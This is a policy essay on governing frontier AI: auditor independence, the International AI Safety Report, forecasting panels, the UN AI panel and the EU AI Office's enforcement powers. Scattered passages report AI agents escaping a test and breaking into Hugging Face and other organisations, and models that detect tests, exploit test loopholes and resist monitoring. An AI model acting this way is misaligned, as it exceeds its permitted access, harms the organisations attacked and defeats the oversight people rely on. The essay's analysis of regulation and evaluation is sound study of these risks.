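| Gujarat, experiment | Yes | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Engineers who repeat some measurements |
| Illinois | Yes, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | No routine check, but state officials get the report |
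| California | No | The company | The company | A state agency can investigate the auditor |
| White House Accord | Promised | The company | The company | The company's board committee |

In how auditors are chosen and paid, all three AI auditing systems are closer to Gujarat's old system than to its reformed one. Their bans on conflicts of interest are sensible, and AI auditors may care more about their reputations than Gujarat's did. But Gujarat's rules on auditors' qualifications did not prevent false reports.

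Illinois could change this without raising taxes. Large developers already have to pay a share of the state agency's administrative costs, so the state could collect audit fees in the same way and assign the auditors itself. It could also pay a second team to repeat part of some audits. If the first auditors did not know which parts would be repeated, they would have a reason to do all of them properly.

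Developers could fairly object to showing their secrets to an auditor they distrust. The state could let them reject one candidate for a stated reason, such as a connection with a competitor, before it drew another name. A more serious problem is the shortage of auditors. With only three qualified groups in the country, the same people would keep returning to the same companies, and choosing them at random would do little to stop them from becoming too friendly with the companies they audit. Random selection would still prevent a company from rewarding lenient auditors with another contract.

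### Where the comparisons break down

INPO could compare dozens of operators running similar machines, but only six companies signed the Accord, and one of them, Nvidia, is mainly a chip maker. A closed meeting of six chief executives can still embarrass the one with the worst rating, perhaps more than a meeting of 50 would. But inspectors borrowed from other companies would nearly always come from a direct competitor. Having so few companies also makes it harder to learn whether a system works. Duflo and her colleagues needed hundreds of plants to measure an effect on pollution, and nobody can run a similar experiment on six AI developers.

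Measurement is a bigger obstacle. An engineer in Gujarat could measure a chimney's emissions and compare them with a legal limit. An AI auditor has no agreed limit for how deceptive a model may be or how much it may help with a cyberattack. If a second team got a different result, the first report might be false, or the second team might have used better prompts or a newer version of the model. Repeat tests can deter false reports only if competent testers would usually agree.

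Some parts of an AI audit are easier to repeat. Two auditors should agree on whether a company ran the tests it promised before a release, kept records of its agents' actions or let its safety staff report to the board. Illinois is therefore right to begin with compliance, even though this leaves out the most important question. A second team could check compliance as soon as audits start, while researchers work on better tests of the models.

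AI companies also compete with each other more than nuclear utilities did in 1979. Most American utilities then had a local monopoly, so a utility lost no customers by explaining how to prevent a valve from sticking. An AI company that explains how it controls its agents may also reveal how it trains them. Cooperation also carries legal risk. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development, and regular meetings to set common standards could attract more. INPO survived when many utilities began to compete, which shows that rivals can keep such a system going, though not that they would have created one.

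The offshore oil industry is a closer test of that. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, a presidential commission studied INPO and recommended a similar safety institute for oil companies, which do compete. It warned against housing the institute in the American Petroleum Institute, because the API also lobbied for the industry. In 2011, the companies set up the Center for Offshore Safety within the API. The AI companies have not yet created a common body, so they could still keep their safety standards separate from their lobbying.

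AI companies also lack the fear that the utilities shared after Three Mile Island, when they had all seen what one bad operator could do to them. AI companies do not agree on what an equivalent accident would be, or whether it would hurt them all. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, yet four months later investors paid a record sum for shares in Anthropic, whose own models had broken into three organisations. But six rivals signed the Accord after that summer's incidents, so they may have begun to see a common danger. Developers outside the Accord, including foreign companies and groups that release models for anyone to download, could still cause an accident that damages its members.

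Law can give companies a common interest in safety when they do not already feel one. Since 1975, US law has made every reactor owner liable for part of the compensation if damage from a serious accident at any plant exceeds that plant's insurance. Each owner could now owe more than $150 million per reactor. A similar rule for AI might, to use invented numbers, divide $12 billion of uninsured damage equally among six developers, at $2 billion each. Every developer would then have a strong financial reason to want strict audits of the others.

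Careful companies would complain about paying for careless ones. Courts would also first have to find that a particular model had caused the damage. Nuclear operators accepted a similar burden partly because the same law limited their total liability. AI developers might ask for such a limit too, and the public would then bear any loss above it.

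## Expert assessment for governments: the International AI Safety Report

Most governments have nothing like AISI and cannot test a frontier model themselves. The International AI Safety Report is meant to give all of them the same evidence. It is a yearly review of existing research on what the most capable AI systems can do, what dangers they pose and how well safeguards work. More than 100 experts contribute to it, led by Yoshua Bengio. They cannot make a company do anything, so the report's influence depends on whether governments believe it.

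### Who writes it and who has the last word

The International AI Safety Report originated at the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where governments asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026.

The British government commissioned the report, according to the PR Newswire announcement *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Nine of the 14 people in the secretariat work for AISI, and the other five work for Mila, an AI institute in Quebec that Bengio advises. A British minister who disliked the findings could not change them, but could withdraw support for the next edition.

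A team of more than 30 people drafted the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and outside specialists read the early drafts. Three groups then commented on a combined draft. One was a panel of advisers nominated by governments and international bodies, including 29 countries, the EU and the United Nations. The others were a group of leading researchers and a group from companies and civil society. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part.

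None of these groups has a veto. The governments' nominees gave "technical feedback only", and the writers adopted the comments they thought appropriate. Bengio is ultimately responsible for the text. The writers recommend no policies, and they warn that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

### How the climate panel does it

The best-known model for such a report is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations bodies set up in 1988. Its scientists write long assessments, each with a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates must then agree on every sentence of the summary. The scientists attend, and can refuse wording that contradicts the full assessment.

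Government approval gives the findings unusual force because the member governments cannot then easily dismiss them as the opinion of a few scientists. In 2021 these governments, including those of oil exporters, accepted that human activity had unequivocally warmed the climate.

But approval also lets governments remove what embarrasses them. In 2014 delegates cut charts from an IPCC summary because the charts grouped countries' emissions by income, though the material stayed in the longer report. The process is also slow, with more than eight years between the IPCC's last two synthesis reports, in 2014 and 2023. The sixth assessment cycle, which produced the 2023 report, began in October 2015, before OpenAI was founded.

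The International AI Safety Report is published without formal approval from governments, which makes it faster to produce. But this also means no government has accepted its findings, so a minister can ignore them without contradicting anything her own delegates agreed to.

### What the names add

A warning from a single source is easy to discount, because people may suspect an AI company of advertising its model's power or a country of trying to slow a rival's industry. The report's long list of contributors makes both suspicions less plausible. Bengio's senior advisers include the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, and Daron Acemoglu, an economist. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are well known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, also contributed. China nominated an adviser, which makes it harder for Chinese officials to call the report a Western project.

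Nominees also give governments an expert in their own country to consult. Australia's official page on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the country's representative as Liming Zhu of CSIRO, the national science agency.

The United States is not among the nominating countries. American academics wrote parts of the report and American companies reviewed it, but the government with the most power over those companies has not backed it.

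Prestige can also make thin evidence look stronger. METR's time horizon measure comes from one non-profit and covers mainly software tasks, but it reaches ministers in a report backed by experts from dozens of countries. Bengio and colleagues do explain the measure's weaknesses, including that its tasks are much less messy than real work. Some of the writers come from Apollo Research, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, so the report is not fully independent of the small field it reviews.

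### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues want to help policymakers with the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and waiting too long. A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows what a government needs to know. Suppose that a safeguard costs £100 million and would prevent £2 billion of damage if a suspected danger is real, but only if work starts this year. The safeguard is worth its cost on average when:

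Chance that the danger is real × £2 billion > £100 million

The chance has to be above 5%. If the safeguard has only a 50% chance of working, the threshold rises to 10%. Neither case requires conclusive evidence. But if good evidence is likely to arrive next year and the safeguard would still be in time, waiting is better because the government might save the £100 million.

The report rarely gives the probability that this calculation needs. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) records that some experts thought the worst risks were decades away, while others expected severe dangers within a few years. This describes the disagreement honestly, but it is little help to a minister who has to set a budget. The second edition adds that it may include a risk even if that risk is unlikely, mild or needs no policy response.

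Bengio is blunter when he speaks for himself. In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio*, he said that AI was advancing much faster than ways of managing its risks, and that countries had a rational interest in reaching an international agreement. The report contains no such advice, probably because so many governments and companies would have objected to some part of it. AISI needs to convince only one government, and the British prime minister acted on its November letter within a day.

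### A finding that dated within months

The second edition covers evidence published before December 2025 and came out about two months after that cut-off, which is quick for a 220-page report. The writers had published short updates the previous autumn because they thought the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report".

One of their main findings still dated almost at once. They wrote that AI agents could complete software tasks that take a person about 30 minutes, with an 80% success rate, and that this length was doubling roughly every seven months. On 8 May 2026 METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, also at 80%. At the report's rate, the increase from 30 to 186 minutes should have taken:

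log₂(186 ÷ 30) × 7 months = 18 months

Counting from the cut-off, agents should have reached that level in about June 2027, but they reached it five months after the cut-off. The report's figure for a 50% success rate, just over two hours, was already out of date on the day of publication, because METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was more than five hours.

The writers used the best trend published at the time, but it changed soon afterwards. They could avoid much of this problem by keeping such numbers in an online table and correcting it whenever a new result appears. Their explanations have lasted better. In February they warned that models increasingly recognised when they were being tested and exploited loopholes in tests. Five months later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face.

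The same edition states that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, which it defined as having no clear way to regain control. OpenAI did stop its agents, so the statement was not exactly wrong. But a government that read it in February had little reason to prepare for what happened in July.

### Whether forecasters can supply the foresight

If evidence tends to arrive late, governments might ask experts what they expect. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, has asked them since 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which will run for three years. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a survey of leading AI experts and superforecasters, people who predicted political events unusually well in earlier tournaments. The panel has 60 superforecasters, and its experts include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people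 from industry. The institute also surveys about 1,400 members of the public. Participants answer new questions each month, giving probabilities and reasons.

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how well AI would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from such results that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

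This example is less dramatic than it looks. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, while 14% would have meant about two. Earlier models had between them already solved three. But other questions point the same way:

| Measure | Median expert forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hard programming problems | 14% in 2026 | 33% soon after the December 2025 survey |
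| Length of software tasks at 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |

The second forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Bengio and colleagues included the third in their report, and AI passed it within eight months. The FrontierMath result comes from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd, a member of the panel, found that his own early forecasts had also been too slow. He thinks this was partly because nobody could tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue.

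Making every forecast more dramatic would be the wrong way to correct for this, because Todd found that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far. AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Experts may be better at judging how slowly economies change than how quickly test scores rise, and a government needs to know about both.

Expertise does not guarantee accuracy either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 short-term questions were known, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well on them. The institute does not yet know whether forecasters who are accurate over three years are also accurate over eight.

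The wording of a question also affects what the answers mean. The panel's first survey asked what percentage of panellists would say in 2030 that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. This differs from asking how likely each outcome is, since someone who is certain what will happen may still expect the panel to split 60–40 over whether to call it moderate or rapid. The institute revised its report after readers objected.

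### Ranges and scenarios

A median forecast leaves out most of what a panel knows. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. On the programming benchmark, the median expert expected 33% by 2030, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60%.

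Forecast ranges can change what a government does. In spring 2026 the panel forecast when most of its members would agree that AI could outperform nearly all professionals at non-physical work, at a reasonable cost. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert's forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening by 2039. A government that wanted a 75% chance of being ready in time would have to finish its preparations by 2039, eleven years before the median date. If experts are still underestimating progress, it should aim for an earlier date.

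Bengio and colleagues use four scenarios from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to describe different futures, and consider all four plausible.

| Progress to 2030 | What AI can do in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Some tasks that take people hours, but unreliably | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster after 1960 |
| Slows | Useful work as an assistant on a computer | Antibiotics, once scientists had made the easy discoveries |
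| Continues | Many professional tasks that take people a month | The steady doubling of computer chips' power |
| Accelerates | All cognitive work at least as well as people | DNA sequencing, which new methods made ever faster |

An official can use the table to look for measures that make sense in every scenario. Better incident reporting would be useful even if progress stalled, whereas a large retraining scheme for office workers might not be. The scenarios have no probabilities attached, which is a weakness because a minister can plan for whichever is most convenient.

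Readers can check a scenario that includes dates and numbers. The AI 2027 scenario, published in 2025, describes very rapid progress towards superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's creators, calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed it described. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. They were grading their own work, but readers can repeat the comparison.

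Political change is harder to quantify than technical progress. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed an older scenario for 2026 and concluded that its technical predictions had mostly held up but its political and cultural ones mostly had not. Nardo argues that politics now matters more to how AI develops, so good technical forecasters may become less useful guides.

### The United Nations panel

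Governments now have a second source of expert advice, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the Assembly then appointed its members by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. They serve in a personal capacity for three years.

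| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley summit, 2023 | General Assembly, 2025 | Two UN bodies, 1988 |
| Subject | New risks from the most capable AI | AI's opportunities, risks and effects | Climate change |
| Control of the text | Writers, under the chair | The panel's members | Governments approve summaries |
| Timing | Yearly, with updates | Yearly, with short briefs | Several years per assessment |

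The panel has a much broader mandate than Bengio's report. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026), published on 1 July, covers subjects including agriculture, education, human rights and child safety. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their second edition, partly to avoid overlap, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects.

Both bodies inform policy without prescribing it, but they describe the evidence dilemma differently. In its announcement, as quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the UN panel warns that clear evidence may come too late to act on. The quoted passage does not mention the other half of the dilemma, the drawbacks of acting too soon.

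Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel laureate who leads the panel with Bengio, told reporters that the panel included a finding only if it had broad scientific consensus. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) quotes her as calling the result "the best available evidence at this moment". The rule helps protect the panel's 40 members, who come from 37 countries, against charges of bias. It could also exclude early warnings that only a few specialists accept, even though warnings are most useful at that stage.

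Even so, the panel has been fast and blunt. On 21 September, about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it issued a brief on the incident without waiting for editing. The announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), warned that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The panel treated the incident as evidence about how companies train agents as well as about poor cybersecurity, though it did not predict a severe loss of control. No government had to approve the wording, whereas an IPCC-style session would have given the United States a chance to soften it.

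American opposition still limits what the panel can achieve. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, according to the panel's figures in The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. The panel also found that institutions able to assess AI's capabilities and risks independently "remain embryonic". Like the International AI Safety Report, the panel therefore has to rely heavily on evidence from AI companies and a few evaluators.

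Bengio is also involved in both bodies, which makes it easier to divide the work between them. But if he misjudges a risk, both may pass the same mistake on to governments. The General Assembly can appoint different people to the UN panel when the present terms end in February 2029.

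## Powers written into law in advance: the EU AI Office

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that supervises developers of general-purpose AI models. Its powers come from the AI Act, which applies in all 27 member states. The Act lets the Commission demand documents from a developer, test its models, fine it and take a model off the European market. AISI and the US centre have no such powers.

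The Commission could first use these powers on 2 August 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. By early December it had sent AI companies several rounds of questions but had not announced a formal investigation or a fine.

### A threshold that a developer can see coming

The strictest duties in the Act apply to models with "systemic risk" (roughly, those that could cause serious harm across the EU). Nobody can measure this risk reliably before a model exists, so the legislators used computing power as a stand-in. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, presumes systemic risk if training a model took more than 10^25 operations (single calculations, such as additions). Ten thousand chips that each do 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach the threshold in about 29 days. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in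 the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of such training at tens of millions of euros.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that legislators expected developers to know this in advance, because training on this scale takes so much planning. The Office can therefore find out about a model while its developer is still training it, whereas METR and AISI find out when the developer chooses to tell them.

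The threshold therefore resembles the companies' if-then commitments, but it is compulsory and depends on the size of the training run rather than on a dangerous capability.

*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a developer can challenge the presumption by trying to show that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as the model's size and the amount of training data. It can change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. In July 2026 the threshold was still 10^25.

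Every developer of a general-purpose model has to write technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists further duties for models with systemic risk. Their developers must:

- test the model, including by attacking its safeguards
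- assess and reduce the risks it poses
- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities
- protect the model, and the buildings and machines that hold it, from cyberattack.

These duties also apply to models that anyone can download. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed. Meta has refused to sign, so it must show that it complies in another way.

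### From alert to fine

The Commission can begin an inquiry itself, or a scientific panel can prompt one. The panel's 60 independent experts serve renewable two-year terms, and at most three can come from any one country. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the former FHI administrator, as its chair. Bengio and Apollo Research's Marius Hobbhahn are members, and so is METR's Hjalmar Wijk, who helped investigate OpenAI's agents.

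A "qualified alert" is the panel's formal warning to the Office about a particular model. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel must have reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk, and it must set out the facts and its reasons. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* adds that a majority of the members must agree, which means at least 31 of the 60.

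The majority rule protects companies from alerts backed by only a few alarmed scientists, but it could also block a warning that only a few specialists can judge. Some of those specialists also have a conflict of interest, because an evaluator who votes for an alert about a company may need that company's permission to examine its next model. The panel's members publish declarations of their interests, which at least makes such conflicts visible.

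After an alert, or without one, the Commission can take four steps:

1. **Ask questions.** The Commission sends a request for information with a deadline and a warning about fines for false or incomplete answers. The developer "shall supply the information requested", in the words of the European Commission's *Article 91* page. The panel can also ask the Commission to send a request on its behalf.
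2. **Test the model.** The Office can do this if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* page says the Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to do the testing.
3. **Require changes.** If the tests raise a serious and well-supported concern, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk. It can also have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The European Commission's *Article 93* page does not make a test a condition of withdrawal, only that the measure be necessary and appropriate.
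4. **Impose a fine.** The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of €600 million, whereas Illinois can seek at most $3 million for a repeated violation.

The Office may hold talks with the developer before any of the first three steps. If, during talks about corrective measures, the developer offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding. This could be one of the most useful parts of the Act, because Anthropic could not drop such a commitment on its own, whereas it has rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy several times without needing anyone's consent.

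### More than five years from proposal to enforcement

| Date | What happened or will happen |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| December 2023 | The European Parliament and member governments reach a political agreement |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of new general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
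| December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 and August 2027, but the EU postponed them in July 2026. The start date for the rules on general-purpose models did not change. The 2021 proposal dealt mainly with particular uses of AI, and legislators added separate duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations.

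AI agents improved a great deal between the political agreement and the start of enforcement, a period of 32 months. The growth in their time horizons over that period depends on the doubling time, for which METR and others have given estimates between about seven months and four:

Growth = 2^(32 ÷ doubling time in months)

| Doubling time | Doublings in 32 months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
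| 7 months | 4.6 | 24 times |
| 4 months | 8 | 256 times |

METR's measurements fit the second row better. Between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and METR's test of Claude Mythos Preview 36 months later, time horizons grew at least 274-fold, or one doubling every 4.4 months.

It does not follow that AI became 256 times as dangerous. Suppose that an agent's time horizon grows 256-fold, from 5 minutes to 21 hours and 20 minutes. METR's curve, in its simplest form (b = 1), gives these chances of success at three harmful tasks:

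| Time the task takes a person | Chance before | Chance after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 33% | 99% | 3 times |
| 20 hours | 0.4% | 52% | 124 times |
| 2,000 hours | 0.004% | 1% | 253 times |

The short task was already feasible when the legislators reached their agreement, and the longest one still nearly always fails. The middle row matters most to a regulator, because that attack was almost impossible then and now works half the time. The risk also depends on whether anyone tries the attack, how well the model's safeguards work and how much damage a success would do. It depends too on how good the defenders are, and they can use the better models as well.

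### Too few people on fixed pay

The Office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The safety team had 38 people and the compliance team 34. AISI, which has no enforcement powers, had more than 100 technical staff.

Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports an estimate that about 35 people oversee the most capable models and that the job probably needs more than 150. Recruitment is slow, largely because rigid EU pay scales cannot compete with AI companies' salaries. AISI had the same problem and partly addressed it by paying an allowance for scarce skills.

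The EU budget pays for the Office, so no donor or AI company can cut off its money. But the Office can't simply hire more people when its work grows. Soares reports that the Commission had only proposed 38 extra posts, which depended on the EU's 2027 budget, although AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described them as an expansion already under way. If the Commission gets all 38 posts and assigns them to the safety and compliance teams, those two teams will have 110 people in total.

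To get more expertise, the Commission has also appointed a lead scientific adviser on testing, and it can hire members of the scientific panel to carry out evaluations. It is building secure facilities where it can test the most advanced models itself, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September. Outside experts can help with a single investigation, but permanent staff still have to choose the right questions and recognise a misleading answer.

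Expertise may matter more as models improve. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect tests and change their behaviour. Full access to a model's internals and training records does not solve that problem, so the right to demand source code is less useful than it appears.

### Four months of questions

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, 22 days after it gained the power to enforce them. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported the requests by then.

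In one set of requests, the Office asked leading developers how they secured their models, used outside evaluators and monitored models after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Much of the Office's first action was therefore about copyright.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could be misleading. According to Mondaq, a company does not have to reply when the Office sends a simple request about certain AI systems, but requests about general-purpose models are binding.

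In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' computers, and on 6 November it sent both companies more questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were responsible and what had happened in Europe. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

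Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires. But the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies do not always know what their agents are doing. Developers can't report incidents they haven't noticed, so the Commission has good reason to ask about monitoring too.

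Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control. In early November the Commission's page on the panel mentioned this meeting but no qualified alert. An alert would have added little by then, because the Commission was already questioning the companies. Alerts should be more useful for dangers that have not yet made the news.

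### What computing power misses

Training compute is an imperfect guide to danger. Engineers estimate it with a simple formula:

Operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. Training one with 120 billion parameters on the same number of tokens takes 1.08 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, though the larger model may be no more dangerous.

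Better training methods are a bigger problem because they let a developer build an equally capable model with less compute. Pinsent Masons discussed the implications for the threshold after the Chinese company DeepSeek produced strong models with comparatively little compute. Training compute also does not reflect some of the improvement from letting a model work longer on each answer.

Changing the threshold would solve only part of this. A lower threshold would cover efficient models but give a small office more models to supervise. A higher one, such as Illinois's 10^26, would let the staff concentrate on the frontier but miss efficient models that are just as capable. The Commission could raise the threshold and then designate the dangerous exceptions one by one, but it would need enough testers to find them.

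Compute is still a reasonable first filter, because developers know how much they will use before training begins, but can only test capabilities later. The filter depends on developers reporting compute honestly. Uuk reports that in November several campaign groups, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about compute and test results.

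### Models outside the Office's reach

A company can avoid some of the Act by keeping a model out of Europe. In spring 2026 the Commission met with Anthropic four or five times about Mythos without getting access to the model, although AISI had already tested it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* contrasts this with OpenAI, which had offered the Commission access to one of its models. The Commission can now demand access, but its main threat is to remove a model from the market, which has little effect on a company that has not released the model there.

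A developer that withholds a model from Europe loses customers there, so few companies will do it for long with a product they want to sell widely. Withholding a model is much easier when it is meant for a small number of American partners. Europe would then be unable to use the model to defend its computers, and could still be harmed if agents running on the model escaped.

A related dispute is whether the Act covers models that are not yet on sale. The Act contains exemptions for research, and most of the OpenAI agents studied after the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model. If the exemptions cover that model, much of the incident may lie outside the Act. Virkkunen says the rules apply throughout a model's life cycle. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. In October, *‘AI must remain under human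 direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches.

Concerns about trade could also lead the Commission to decide against a justified fine. After it fined Google €890 million under a different law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. The AI Office is not an independent agency, and the commissioners above it have to think about trade with the United States as well as AI.

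Even supporters of enforcement disagree about priorities. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models and act before a major incident. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned in Dagens PS against letting headlines about hacking and loss of control take up all of the staff's time. The Office has too few staff to do everything both of them want, and its first investigations should focus on serious, irreversible harms.

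### A slow law and a quick power

The Act was slow to arrive, but the Commission did not need another law when agents began escaping from tests. It sent its first requests about three weeks after its powers took effect. That autumn, Britain's government was still saying it might legislate, and the compulsory audits in Illinois will not begin until 2028. The Act's duties had also applied to new models since August 2025, so OpenAI and Anthropic already had to report serious incidents when their agents escaped.

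This is a good argument for giving a regulator broad powers before anyone knows which danger will appear. The legislators had to require developers to assess risks and report incidents, and let officials investigate, but they did not have to predict the attack on Hugging Face.

But sending questions is the easiest use of these powers. The Office sent its specific questions about escaped agents almost three months after the attack. A full evaluation would take longer, because the Office must consult the AI Board, get access and find qualified testers. If an evaluation took six months and agents' time horizons doubled every four months, they would be nearly three times as long by the end.

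The Commission could shorten this delay by agreeing on access arrangements with each large developer and choosing its outside testers now. It could also publish the conditions under which it would ask a developer to withdraw a model. Developers would then know what to expect, and the commissioners would find it harder to ignore a dangerous test result for the sake of trade.
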